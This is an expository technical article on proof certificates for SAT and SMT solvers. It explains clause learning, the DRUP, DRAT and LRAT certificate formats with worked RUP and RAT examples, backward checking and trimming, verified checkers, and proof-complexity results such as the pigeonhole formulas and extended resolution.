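# Proof certificates for the answers of untrusted SAT and SMT solvers

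## Why an "unsatisfiable" answer needs evidence

A SAT (satisfiability) solver is a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a propositional formula makes the formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to look for faults in chip designs and software, including software for railways, aircraft and cars. Mathematicians use them on questions that come down to a huge but finite number of cases. People often want the answer to be "unsatisfiable", meaning that no assignment makes the formula true. For example, an engineer writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a circuit can reach some bad state, and hopes that it is unsatisfiable. A proof certificate is a file that the solver writes alongside an "unsatisfiable" answer so that a much smaller program, the checker, can confirm the answer without relying on the solver.

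### The two answers

A propositional formula consists of variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause is an "or" of literals, so a single true literal makes it true. Solvers normally take formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is an "and" of clauses. Every propositional formula has an equivalent in that form, so the restriction costs no generality. Darbari, Fischer and Marques-Silva, in *Industrial-Strength Certified SAT Solving through Verified SAT Proof Checking* (2010), give a small example with two variables and four clauses, where ∨ stands for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

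(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b)

Each of the four ways to assign true and false to a and b makes exactly one clause false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, the last clause fails if both variables are true, and the first fails if both are false. In DIMACS, the notation solvers read, the formula is `1 2 0 -1 2 0 1 -2 0 -1 -2 0`, where 1 stands for a, 2 stands for b, a minus sign marks negation and a 0 ends each clause.

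Without its last clause the formula is satisfiable, and a solver would return the assignment that makes both variables true. Anyone can check this answer, however the solver found it, by going through the clauses once and finding a true literal in each. Wetzler, Heule and Hunt point out in *Mechanical Verification of SAT Refutations with Extended Resolution* (2013) that this work grows only linearly with the size of the formula.

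A formula is unsatisfiable if no assignment satisfies it. The four assignments to two variables are easy to list, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments, and even a puzzle-sized formula with 155 variables has about 4.6 × 10⁴⁶. If a solver answers only "unsatisfiable", the user has nothing to inspect. Goldberg and Novikov wrote in *Verification of Proofs of Unsatisfiability for CNF Formulas* (2003) that the user then "has to rely on the reputation of the SAT-solver".

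### How a solver searches

Until the late 1990s, most solvers were built around a procedure called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The solver picks an unassigned variable and guesses its value, a step called a decision. If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining literal must be true, so the solver sets it. This may force a literal in another clause, and the chain of forced assignments is called unit propagation. If all the literals of a clause become false, the solver has reached a conflict. It goes back to the latest guess it hasn't yet flipped and flips it. If no such guess remains, the formula is unsatisfiable.

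Modern solvers add clause learning, and the resulting method is called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). At each conflict, the solver traces back through the propagations that led to it and derives a new clause that rules out the combination of values responsible. In the four-clause example, suppose the solver guesses that a is true. The clause (¬a ∨ b) then forces b to be true, which makes (¬a ∨ ¬b) false. Together, these two clauses imply ¬a, so the solver adds ¬a as a one-literal clause. Now a must be false, so (a ∨ b) forces b to be true, which makes (a ∨ ¬b) false. Because this second conflict doesn't depend on a guess, the solver can derive the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true, and it reports "unsatisfiable".

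Learning saves nothing on a formula this small, but on a large one the learned clause keeps the solver from searching the same hopeless region again under different guesses. Solvers can learn more than 50,000 clauses a second, according to a question put to a panel in *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning* (Bjørner, Heule and colleagues, 2025), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl. That many clauses would soon slow unit propagation, so the solver deletes many of them during the search. It also simplifies the formula before the search (preprocessing) and at intervals during it (inprocessing). It may shorten clauses or eliminate variables, and some solvers introduce new variables as abbreviations for combinations of old ones. A few of these steps add clauses that do not follow from the formula, and are safe only because they never turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable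 one.

Some mistakes in such code are much harder to detect than others. If a solver wrongly drops a clause, it may return an assignment that doesn't satisfy the original formula, and the simple test above exposes the error. But wrongly adding even one clause among millions may exclude every satisfying assignment, and nothing in the resulting "unsatisfiable" answer shows that it is false. Wetzler and colleagues add that the error can lie in the idea behind a new technique as well as in the code. Competition solvers have given wrong answers.

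An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver handles formulas that also involve numbers, bit-vectors, functions and other theories. It typically combines a SAT solver with a separate reasoning procedure for each theory, which makes it an even larger program to trust. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Haniel Barbosa, who works on the SMT solver cvc5, spoke of 30 procedures that are each as hard as SAT solving.

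### Testing, proving and checking

Developers often test solvers by fuzzing, in which a tool generates large numbers of odd inputs and checks for failures. Fuzzing finds real faults but, as Bjørner and colleagues note, it cannot show that none are left. Someone also has to know the right answer to a test formula to recognize a wrong "unsatisfiable". Comparing the answers of several solvers helps, though perhaps less than one would hope, because solvers descended from the same program can inherit the same mistake. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2024) report that all of the top ten solvers in the 2022 SAT competition were descendants of a single program, Kissat.

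A more ambitious remedy is to prove the solver correct. This means writing a mathematical specification of what the solver should do, then proving that the program meets it on every input. The proof is done in a proof assistant, a system in which a small kernel checks every step. Fleury and Lammich observe in *Porting IsaSAT to LLVM (and Inprocessing)*, the slides for a 2023 talk, that a certificate must be checked for each file, whereas a proof about the solver covers all inputs and adds no overhead when the solver runs.

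By 2013 several groups had verified DPLL solvers or basic CDCL ones, but Wetzler and colleagues pointed out that nobody had verified some standard techniques, such as shortening learned clauses. *Verification of a DPLL Transition System in Rocq* (Dijkstra and Ahrens, 2026) shows how much work it takes to verify even DPLL, the older method. The development, written in the proof assistant Rocq, has 3,555 lines, of which 2,403 are proof scripts, and proves that DPLL always terminates with the right answer. The largest formula the solver handled had 155 variables and 1,135 clauses. The solver, which Dijkstra and Ahrens present as a proof of concept, has no clause learning or restarts, and it keeps its data in lists that it must walk through from the start.

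Biere and colleagues call IsaSAT the only competitive fully verified SAT solver. It is a CDCL solver with some inprocessing, verified by about 200,000 lines of proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. It beat every unverified entrant at a 2021 challenge with a 200-second limit, but finished last at the 2022 SAT competition. Given 5,000 seconds for each problem from that competition, the 2023 version solved 166 and the original version solved 40. The 2023 version still lacked variable elimination, a major simplification technique, and relied on an unverified C program to read the input. Rechecking the Isabelle proofs took about two hours.

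The remaining option is to leave the solver unverified and check each answer. The solver records evidence as it works, and a checker accepts or rejects it. Wetzler and colleagues, who later wrote the widely used checker DRAT-trim, gave the reasons that seem to have settled the matter in practice. Solvers change constantly, each new implementation would need a new proof, and a fast program is hard to keep simple enough to verify. If the checker is verified instead, one proof covers every solver that writes the agreed format. In the slides *Mechanically-Verified Validation of Satisfiability Solvers*, Wetzler adds that each advance in solving technique means more proof work for anyone who verifies solvers. Darbari and colleagues had earlier noted that without a fresh proof for each version, users are locked into the one solver that has a proof.

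The difference in size is large. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler's page *DRUP checker* offers a basic checker in slightly more than 100 lines of C. (That checker is slow and comes without a correctness proof, so the comparison with IsaSAT's 200,000 lines flatters it. The gap is still wide enough to survive a good deal of correction.)

Checking a certificate can also reveal errors that a proof of the solver's correctness cannot rule out. A verified solver can still give a wrong answer if the hardware misbehaves during a long run, and Bjørner and colleagues list faulty hardware, compiler bugs and cosmic rays among the sources of error that a verified checker can catch. The solver also does not have to be free of bugs. Goldberg and Novikov noticed that their checking procedure could accept a clause that the solver had deduced by mistake, if the clause followed anyway. This is harmless because the user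 only needs a correct answer about this formula. A third party can also keep the formula and the certificate and check them years later without the solver.

In exchange, the user gives up any guarantee about the next run. The solver may run forever or produce a certificate that fails the check. Darbari and colleagues' checker prints "don't know" when a certificate fails, because the formula may still be unsatisfiable. The certificate format must also be able to express every technique the solver uses, and specialists disagree about whether current formats can. Fleury and Lammich say that they cannot represent every technique, while Heule, Hunt and Wetzler say on their *DRAT-trim* page that DRAT-trim handles all known ones. Both may be right, in a sense, if a format allows a step in principle but needs an impractical number of lines to express it.

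### From clause lists to LRAT

The first certificates spelled out the reasoning in full. Their basic rule was resolution, which takes two clauses, one containing a literal and the other its negation, and combines the remaining literals into a new clause. The step from (¬a ∨ b) and (¬a ∨ ¬b) to ¬a in the example above is a resolution. Every clause that CDCL learns comes from a series of resolutions, so a solver can in principle list them all, and a checker can replay them quickly. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler explain in *Bridging the Gap Between Easy Generation and Efficient Verification of Unsatisfiability Proofs* that few solvers adopted this approach because the files could run to hundreds of gigabytes and extracting the steps in the right order required difficult changes to the solver. They counted four solvers that wrote resolution proofs, each in its own format.

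In 2003, Goldberg and Novikov proposed leaving out the resolution steps. The solver writes only the clauses it learns, in order. To verify that each clause follows, the checker assumes the clause is false and uses unit propagation to look for a conflict. For the four-clause formula, the entire certificate is ¬a followed by the empty clause. Solvers needed only slight changes. When Goldberg and Novikov tested the method with their own solver, BerkMin, writing the clauses to disk took about 10% of the running time. The checker had more work to do, because it had to search for conflicts that a resolution proof would have spelled out.

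The SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 ran special tracks for solvers that certified their "unsatisfiable" answers, but checking remained slow. A major reason was that the checker kept every clause and used them all in each propagation, while the solver had deleted many it no longer needed. DRUP, introduced in 2013, lets the solver record its deletions as well, on lines that begin with the letter d. Heule and colleagues found that this cut checking time by a factor of about ten on medium-to-hard problems, bringing it close to the solver's own running time.

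DRUP could not justify simplifications that add clauses the formula does not imply. DRAT, introduced with the checker DRAT-trim in 2014, allows many such clauses under a broader rule, which requires only that adding them keep a satisfiable formula satisfiable. DRAT also allows certificates to introduce new variables.

In 2017, *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, by Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, introduced LRAT, which extends DRAT with hints that show the checker where to look, so that it no longer has to search. This mattered most for checkers that are themselves verified. *Efficient, Verified Checking of Propositional Proofs*, by Heule, Hunt and colleagues, describes one certificate that the unverified DRAT-trim checked in about 1.5 seconds and an early verified checker in about a week. Their new verified checker, using LRAT, took under 3 seconds. The hints account for only part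 of this speedup, because the early checker also had no support for deletion and used slow data structures. The solver does not have to supply the hints, because DRAT-trim can work them out afterwards from a DRAT certificate. DRAT-trim needs no more trust than the solver does, since the verified checker tests every step that the hints point to.

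## How DRAT and LRAT certificates work

A DRAT certificate is a list of edits to a formula. Each line adds or deletes a clause, and the checker applies these edits in order, starting from the original formula. It accepts an added clause only if the clause passes the RUP or RAT test, which guarantees that a satisfiable formula stays satisfiable. If the original formula were satisfiable, every later version would be too. One line, normally the last, adds the empty clause. No assignment satisfies a formula that contains the empty clause, so if the checker accepts every line through this one, the original formula is unsatisfiable.

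### Reverse unit propagation

RUP stands for reverse unit propagation. A clause C = l₁ ∨ … ∨ lₖ is RUP with respect to a formula F if unit propagation on

F ∧ ¬l₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬lₖ

leads to a conflict. This is the test that Goldberg and Novikov proposed for learned clauses.

Any clause C that passes this test follows from F. Suppose some assignment satisfied F and made C false. Unit propagation sets only literals that F and the assumptions force, so every value it sets would agree with this assignment. But propagation ends at a clause of F whose literals are all false, which is impossible if the assignment satisfies F. So no such assignment exists, and adding C excludes none of the assignments that satisfy F.

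Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, applies the test to the four-clause formula from the introduction, with x and y as the variables:

(1) x ∨ y  (2) x ∨ ¬y  (3) ¬x ∨ y  (4) ¬x ∨ ¬y

The first line of the certificate adds the one-literal clause x. The checker assumes x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so the checker accepts x as clause 5. The second line adds the empty clause, which has no literals, so the checker has nothing to assume. Clause 5 makes x true, and clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false.

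The empty clause would have failed as the first line, even though the formula is unsatisfiable, because unit propagation needs a one-literal clause or an assumption to start from, and here it has neither. The test is quick because it only follows forced assignments, without guessing, so the certificate has to supply intermediate clauses such as x wherever forced assignments alone would not reach a conflict.

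Every clause that a CDCL solver learns from a conflict passes the proof checker's test because of how the solver derives it. When unit propagation sets a literal, the clause that forced it is called the literal's reason. At a conflict, the solver takes the clause that has become false and resolves it with the reason for one of the assignments that made it false. It then resolves the result with another reason, and repeats this step until it reaches the learned clause.

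The checker goes through the same chain in reverse order. It assumes that the learned clause is false. In the last reason the solver used, every literal except the one it forced is also in the learned clause. Those literals are therefore false, and the reason forces the remaining literal again. This makes the clause one step earlier in the chain false, so the same argument applies to the reason before that, and so on back to the clause where the conflict arose. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler's *Trimming while Checking Clausal Proofs* traces the "reverse" in the name to this reversal of the search order. In the example, a solver that guesses that x is false finds the conflict in clause 2 and resolves that clause with clause 1 to get x. The checker uses clause 1 first, then clause 2.

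Before storing a learned clause, solvers often shorten it by dropping literals that further resolutions with reason clauses can remove. The shorter clause passes the check for the same reason as the original.

### Clauses that do not follow from the formula

Some preprocessing steps add clauses that the formula does not imply, and no such clause can be RUP. RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology), a rule that goes back to Järvisalo, Heule and Biere, in *Inprocessing Rules*, covers many of them. A clause C is RAT on one of its literals l, called the pivot, if for every clause D in F that contains ¬l,

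C ∨ (D \ {¬l}) is RUP with respect to F,

where D \ {¬l} means D without the literal ¬l. If the combined clause contains some literal together with its negation, it is always true and needs no test.

Heule, Hunt and Wetzler, in *Verifying Refutations with Extended Resolution*, give a small example. Take the formula

(b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c)

and the new clause (¬a ∨ c). The formula does not imply the new clause, since setting a and b to true and c to false satisfies the formula and makes the clause false. But the clause is RAT on ¬a. The only clause that contains a is (a ∨ b). Without a, it adds just b to the new clause, giving (¬a ∨ c ∨ b). If the checker assumes that this is false, b and c are both false, and so is (b ∨ c). The test succeeds.

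To see why adding such a clause C is safe, suppose an assignment satisfies F. If it also satisfies C, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise every literal of C is false, including the pivot l. Flipping l to true makes C true and can falsify only the clauses of F that contain ¬l.

Let D be one of those clauses. The combined clause C ∨ (D \ {¬l}) follows from F, because it is RUP or always true, so the assignment made one of its literals true before the flip. That literal must be in D \ {¬l}, since all of C was false. The flip changes only the pivot's variable, so this literal stays true, and so does D. The new assignment therefore satisfies both F and C. In the small example, the assignment that falsified (¬a ∨ c) had a true. Changing a to false satisfies that clause, and b still satisfies (a ∨ b).

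So a RAT clause may exclude some satisfying assignments, but never all of them. That is a weaker guarantee than most proof systems give. *Towards a Semantics of Unsatisfiability Proofs with Inprocessing* (Philipp and Rebola-Pardo, 2017) gives the example of a variable x that doesn't occur in the formula. The clauses x and ¬x are each RAT, because no clause in the formula contains the opposite literal. But once the solver has added one of them, the other fails the test, as it should, since no assignment satisfies both. By contrast, a clause that is RUP for a formula remains RUP when the formula gains clauses, as *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) notes.

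A clause in a DRAT certificate therefore does not necessarily follow from the original formula. The certificate establishes only that the formula is unsatisfiable.

### New variables

RAT also lets a solver introduce abbreviations. Suppose a formula mentions a and b but not x, and the solver wants x to stand for "a and b". Three clauses express the definition:

(x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), (¬x ∨ a), (¬x ∨ b)

The solver first adds (x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), with x as the pivot. No clause contains ¬x, so there is nothing to test. It then adds (¬x ∨ a), with ¬x as the pivot. Only (x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b) contains x. Removing x leaves (¬a ∨ ¬b), and joining this to (¬x ∨ a) gives a clause that is always true because it contains both a and ¬a. The clause (¬x ∨ b) passes in the same way, because of b and ¬b.

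If x had already occurred in the formula, the checker would also have had to test the older clauses containing x or ¬x. The definition might then have failed the check, and rightly so, because the formula might already constrain x in a way that conflicts with it. Bryant and colleagues point out that when the pivot is a new variable, the step doesn't exclude any assignment to the original variables. Any assignment that satisfied the formula before can still do so with a suitable value for x.

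The web page *DRAT-trim* has an example of a solver technique that relies on this, called bounded variable addition. A formula contains six clauses that pair each of p, q and r with each of s and t:

(p ∨ s), (p ∨ t), (q ∨ s), (q ∨ t), (r ∨ s), (r ∨ t)

The solver introduces a new variable z and adds five clauses:

(z ∨ p), (z ∨ q), (z ∨ r), (¬z ∨ s), (¬z ∨ t)

The three clauses with z pass because ¬z has not yet appeared. For (¬z ∨ s), the checker combines it with each of those three. The combinations are RUP because they contain (p ∨ s), (q ∨ s) and (r ∨ s) respectively, which are all in the formula. The clause (¬z ∨ t) passes in the same way. The solver can now delete the six old clauses. It couldn't have deleted them first, because the tests on (¬z ∨ s) and (¬z ∨ t) depend on them.

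Replacing six clauses with five saves little, but with a hundred variables on each side, 200 clauses could replace 10,000. The formula also contains (¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r) and (¬s ∨ ¬t), and two more lines finish the refutation. The first is the clause z, which is RUP because making z false forces p, q and r to be true, violating (¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r). The second is the empty clause, which is RUP because z forces s and t to be true, violating (¬s ∨ ¬t). Researchers have also devised rules stronger than RAT.

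### Deletion

The checker does not test deletions because they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. An assignment that satisfies all the clauses of a formula still satisfies those that remain after a deletion. A solver therefore cannot use deletions to get a false certificate accepted. But if it deletes an essential clause, the remaining formula may be satisfiable, and then the solver has no certificate because no valid series of lines leads to the empty clause.

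Heule (2016), in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*, gives speed as the main reason for recording deletions, but deletions also affect which clauses pass the RAT check, because a clause must be checked against every clause that contains its negated pivot. Consider again the variable x, which doesn't occur in the formula. Once the solver has added the clause x, it can't add ¬x unless it first deletes that clause. Adding ¬x is then sound because no remaining clause constrains x.

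A checker can ignore every deletion in a certificate that uses only RUP, with no drawback except slower checking. If the certificate also uses RAT steps, ignoring a deletion can change the verdict. DRAT-trim ignores deletions of one-literal clauses by design, so the certificates it accepts differ slightly from those the original definition allows. *Two Flavors of DRAT*, by Rebola-Pardo and Biere, examines this discrepancy.

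### The two files

With 1 for x and 2 for y, the first example looks like this as a DRAT file:

```
1 0
d 1 2 0
d 1 -2 0
0
```

The first line adds x. The next two delete clauses 1 and 2, which contain x and are unnecessary now that x is a clause by itself. The last line adds the empty clause. The certificate would be valid without the deletions.

A DRAT file doesn't mark which lines are RUP and which are RAT. If a clause isn't RUP, the checker tries RAT with the first literal on the line as the pivot, so the order of literals can decide whether a line passes, even though it makes no logical difference to the clause. If 1, 2 and 3 stand for a, b and x, the definition of x as "a and b" takes three lines: `3 -1 -2 0`, `-3 1 0` and `-3 2 0`. A binary version of the format stores each literal in as few bytes as its number needs and, according to Heule, takes up about a third of the space.

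Here is the first example as an LRAT file:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
5 d 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each addition line starts with the new clause's number. The original clauses are numbered 1 to 4, so x becomes clause 5. The clause's literals follow, which for x is only `1`, and a 0 marks their end. After that come the hints, which are the numbers of the clauses that unit propagation uses, in order. The last hint is the clause that becomes false. The hints for x are 1 and 2, as in the RUP check above. The deletion line removes clauses 1 and 2 by number, and the 5 before the `d` only shows where the line belongs in the sequence. Clause 6 is empty, so its line has no literals before the 0, and its hints are 5, 3 and 4.

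RAT lines also contain negative hints. In the earlier formula (b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c), let 1, 2 and 3 stand for a, b and c, and let the clauses be numbered from left to right. The line that adds (¬a ∨ c) is `4 -1 3 0 -2 1 0`. The hint `-2` means clause 2 contains the negated pivot. The `1` after it means clause 1 becomes false when the checker tests the combination with clause 2.

### Checking DRAT from the end

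Forward checking tests each added clause in a certificate in order, starting from the top. It is simple and can begin while the solver is still running, but it also tests the many learned clauses that turn out to be useless.

Goldberg and Novikov proposed going backward instead. Heule and colleagues knew of no available implementation when they wrote DRUP-trim, the predecessor of DRAT-trim. The procedure for RUP clauses runs as follows:

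1. The checker reads the whole certificate and marks the empty clause as needed.
2. It then works from the last line to the first. At a deletion, it puts the clause back. At an addition, it takes the clause out, which leaves the formula as it stood just before that line.
3. If the clause it has taken out is unmarked, it moves on without a test.
4. If the clause is marked, it runs the RUP test. When the test reaches a conflict, the checker marks the clauses that caused it.

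Unit propagation usually sets many literals that have nothing to do with the conflict. To find the clauses responsible, the checker starts at the false clause and works back through the clauses that forced the relevant literals, much as a solver does when it learns a clause. In the four-clause example, the test of the empty clause marks clauses 4, 3 and 5. Clause 5 is the added clause x, so the checker has to test it too, and this marks clauses 2 and 1. If the solver had learned another clause that neither test used, the checker would have skipped it, even if the clause was wrong. This does no harm because the refutation doesn't depend on that clause.

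During propagation, several clauses can often supply the next forced literal. DRAT-trim uses marked clauses first and turns to unmarked ones only when the marked ones force nothing more, a method called core-first propagation. This usually saves time because each newly marked clause from the certificate must be tested later, although Heule and colleagues found exceptions among formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

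When the checker reaches the top of the file, the marked clauses from the original formula form an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formula that is itself unsatisfiable. The core can help an engineer find which requirements conflict. The marked clauses from the certificate form a shorter certificate, and removing the rest is called trimming.

The checker can justify a clause using different earlier clauses from those the solver used. Heule and colleagues tested this with PicoSAT, a solver that can record during the search which clauses each learned clause came from. They changed about ten lines of its code so that it wrote a DRUP certificate instead, and used DRUP-trim to compute the dependencies afterwards. The resulting certificates were 21% smaller on average than those PicoSAT produced from its own records, and the unsatisfiable cores were 11% smaller. PicoSAT also needed only 1% to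 10% of the memory.

RAT clauses take more work to check than RUP clauses. The checker that Heule and colleagues describe in their work on extended resolution tries RUP first, because most clauses pass it. If that fails, it collects every clause that contains the negated pivot and runs a separate RUP test for each. To find those clauses quickly, it has to keep an index of where every literal occurs, which a RUP-only checker doesn't need. In practice, about half of the RAT clauses needed no further test because no clause contained the negated pivot.

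Backward checking can't start until the solver has finished, it is hard to parallelize, and the code that tracks dependencies makes the checker harder to verify.

### Checking LRAT by following hints

Most of the work in a DRAT check is finding the clauses that propagate. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that a single addition may require thousands of propagation steps, of which perhaps only a few contribute to the conflict. The LRAT line for that addition lists the clauses used in those few steps.

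The LRAT checker keeps a list of literals that it treats as false, starting with the literals of the new clause. For each hint in turn, it looks up the clause and removes from it any literals on the list. If nothing remains, the hint's clause is false and the checker accepts the line. If one literal remains, that literal must be true, so the checker adds its negation to the list and goes to the next hint. If two or more remain, the hint is wrong and the checker rejects the certificate.

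For the line `5 1 0 1 2 0`, the list starts with x. Clause 1 is (x ∨ y). Striking out x leaves y, so the checker adds ¬y to the list. Clause 2 is (x ∨ ¬y), and both of its literals are now on the list, so the checker accepts x without looking at clauses 3 and 4.

If the hints before any negative number do not produce a conflict, the line must pass the RAT check. The checker then scans the entire current formula for clauses that contain the negated pivot. Each one must either give a clause that is always true when combined with the new clause, or appear as a negative hint followed by hints that lead to a conflict. The checker must find these clauses itself because a faulty certificate could omit the one that fails. This scan makes a RAT line slow to check when the formula is large, whereas the time to check a RUP line depends mainly on the length of the line and of the clauses it names.

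The hints don't need to be trusted. A wrong hint can make the checker reject a good clause, but it can't make the checker accept a bad one, because the checker itself looks up the clauses it uses to justify each acceptance. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues proved in the proof assistant ACL2 that if their procedure accepts a certificate and the original formula is satisfiable, then the final formula is also satisfiable.

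### Where the hints come from

In the usual pipeline, the solver writes a DRAT certificate, DRAT-trim checks it backward and writes a trimmed LRAT certificate, and a small LRAT checker makes the final check. The LRAT checker reads the original formula, so it doesn't matter whether DRAT-trim read or trimmed the formula correctly. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues observe that DRAT-trim may even turn an incorrect DRAT certificate into a correct LRAT one.

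The arrangement is wasteful, though. The solver already has the reason for each forced literal when it learns a clause, but a DRAT certificate omits these reasons, so DRAT-trim has to search for them again. In 2017 Cruz-Filipe and colleagues still preferred this arrangement because they expected that writing LRAT directly would take solvers considerable time and memory, and might require complicated code. Carneiro and Heule later proposed a compromise called FRAT, in which the solver provides hints where that is easy and a separate program fills in the rest.

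*Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL* (Pollitt, Fleury and Biere, 2023) showed that a leading solver could write all the hints itself with only a small slowdown. For an ordinary learned clause, this takes almost no extra work. The solver already goes through the reasons one by one during conflict analysis, so it records their numbers and writes them in reverse order. If it shortens the clause, it must also look up the reason for each dropped literal, along with the reasons which that reason depends on in turn, and put these at the front of the hints.

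Some simplifications were harder to support in LRAT. For example, from (¬A ∨ B), (¬B ∨ C) and (¬C ∨ A), a solver can infer that A, B and C always have the same value and replace all three with a single variable. In DRAT, it writes out the changed clauses and deletes the old ones. In LRAT, each changed clause also needs its own hints, citing the implications that connect the old literal to its replacement. Pollitt and colleagues also built an LRAT checker into CaDiCaL to catch a bad line as soon as the solver produced it. The whole project took about two months.

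They could leave out RAT hints because neither CaDiCaL nor any top solver in the previous two years' competitions had used reasoning that needed them. That may have changed. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, reports that CaDiCaL produces no RAT steps when a technique called factoring is switched off, which suggests that it can produce them when factoring is on.

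A solver that writes LRAT directly bypasses DRAT-trim, so its certificates aren't trimmed. Pollitt and colleagues wrote lrat-trim to do this. The hints in an LRAT certificate already record which clauses depend on which, so the tool only has to follow them back from the empty clause and drop the clauses it doesn't reach. It trims without examining any literals, and often makes a certificate two to three times smaller.

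Trimming still requires the complete certificate. A checker can instead work forward through the certificate, testing useless clauses too. It can then discard each clause as soon as the solver deletes it, so it needs no more memory than the solver did. Szeider uses forward checking to check certificates while CaDiCaL is still writing them, without saving them to disk. This doesn't work with a solver that writes only DRAT, because the conversion to LRAT starts from a stored file.

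## Stronger proof rules and the length of certificates

Trimming can't make a certificate shorter than the shortest one its rules allow. For some simple formulas, even the shortest certificate containing only RUP clauses is exponentially long, although stronger rules allow short ones. Proof complexity is the branch of theory that studies the length of the shortest proof, regardless of how a solver finds one.

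### Does every unsatisfiable formula have a short certificate?

Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, defined a proof system broadly enough to cover any certificate format. In terms of checkers, a proof system for unsatisfiable formulas is a program that accepts some certificate for every unsatisfiable formula and none for a satisfiable one. The program must run in time polynomial in the length of its input. DRAT and LRAT both meet this definition. A proof system is polynomially bounded if every unsatisfiable formula has a certificate no longer than some fixed polynomial in the formula's length.

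Cook and Reckhow showed that a polynomially bounded proof system exists exactly when NP equals coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence. It contains satisfiability, where the evidence is a satisfying assignment. The class coNP consists of the problems whose "no" answers have such evidence, and it contains unsatisfiability.

If the system exists, its certificates are short evidence of unsatisfiability, so unsatisfiability is in NP. Every problem in coNP reduces to unsatisfiability in polynomial time, so all of coNP is in NP, and swapping "yes" and "no" answers shows that all of NP is in coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, unsatisfiability is in NP, so every unsatisfiable formula has short evidence, and the program that checks this evidence is the proof system.

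Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional proof system is polynomially bounded. If NP and coNP differ, every certificate format, however rich its rules, has formulas whose shortest certificates grow faster than any polynomial. Theorists can sometimes identify such formulas for particular formats. Proving that NP and coNP differ would also prove that P and NP differ, so nobody expects an easy proof.

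### The pigeonhole formulas

The best-known hard formulas for resolution state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. For three pigeons and two holes, let p₂₁ mean that pigeon 2 is in hole 1, and so on. Three clauses give each pigeon a hole:

(p₁₁ ∨ p₁₂), (p₂₁ ∨ p₂₂), (p₃₁ ∨ p₃₂)

Three more keep any two pigeons from sharing hole 1:

(¬p₁₁ ∨ ¬p₂₁), (¬p₁₁ ∨ ¬p₃₁), (¬p₂₁ ∨ ¬p₃₁)

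Hole 2 has three clauses of the same kind. In general the formula has n(n + 1) variables and roughly n³/2 clauses.

Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the shortest resolution proofs of these formulas grow exponentially. For some constant δ > 0 and all large enough n, every resolution proof has at least 2^(δn) steps. A solver that works by resolution therefore cannot avoid this growth through better or luckier guesses.

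A RUP certificate can't be exponentially shorter than a resolution proof, even though each RUP line leaves out the resolution steps behind it. Buss and Thapen (2019), in *DRAT and Propagation Redundancy Proofs Without New Variables*, give the standard argument. Unit propagation sets each variable at most once, and each clause it uses contributes one resolution step. Resolution can therefore derive any RUP clause, or a shorter clause that implies it, in at most as many steps as the current formula has literals. If the original formula and the certificate together contain S literals and lines, the whole certificate expands into at most about S² resolution steps. A lower bound of 2^(δn) for resolution thus gives a lower bound of about 2^(δn/2) for RUP. Deletions don't help, because they only remove clauses that propagation could have used. A CDCL solver that adds only learned clauses needs exponential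 time on the pigeonhole formulas for the same reason.

### Extended resolution

Extended resolution adds one rule to resolution. At any point, the proof may introduce a new variable x as an abbreviation for "a and b" by adding the three clauses that define it. With this rule, the pigeonhole formulas have refutations of polynomial length, as Haken also noted.

The proof assumes that each pigeon has its own hole, then removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. Each step removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, that pigeon moves to the hole the last pigeon left. The remaining pigeons still don't share, and there is still one more pigeon than there are holes.

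New variables describe the arrangement after the move. In the small example, q₁₁ means that pigeon 1 ends up in hole 1, so it abbreviates p₁₁ ∨ (p₁₂ ∧ p₃₁). Likewise, q₂₁ abbreviates p₂₁ ∨ (p₂₂ ∧ p₃₁). Resolution can now derive q₁₁. If pigeon 1 was not in hole 1, it was in hole 2, so pigeon 3 was in hole 1 and pigeon 1 takes its place. The same reasoning gives q₂₁, and checking a few more cases gives (¬q₁₁ ∨ ¬q₂₁). These three clauses are the pigeonhole formula for two pigeons and one hole, which unit propagation refutes. With n holes there are n − 1 rounds, each with about n² abbreviations, so the total length stays polynomial.

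Clauses over the original variables would have to write out what each q stands for, and each round's abbreviations build on those of the round before.

### Larger repairs

RAT is safe because flipping the pivot repairs any assignment that satisfies the formula F but not the new clause C. Propagation redundancy (PR) allows a repair that can change several variables. Along with C, the certificate supplies a witness, a set of values for some of the variables that makes C true. If an assignment satisfies F but falsifies C, overwriting it with the witness's values must give an assignment that satisfies both F and C.

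Let α be the partial assignment that makes C false, and let τ be the witness. The checker simplifies F under each assignment by dropping true clauses and removing false literals from the rest, which gives F|α and F|τ. It accepts C if every clause of F|τ is RUP with respect to F|α. Any assignment that satisfies F and falsifies C satisfies F|α, and therefore F|τ, so it still satisfies F after the values in τ overwrite its own. RAT is the special case in which τ differs from α only at the pivot.

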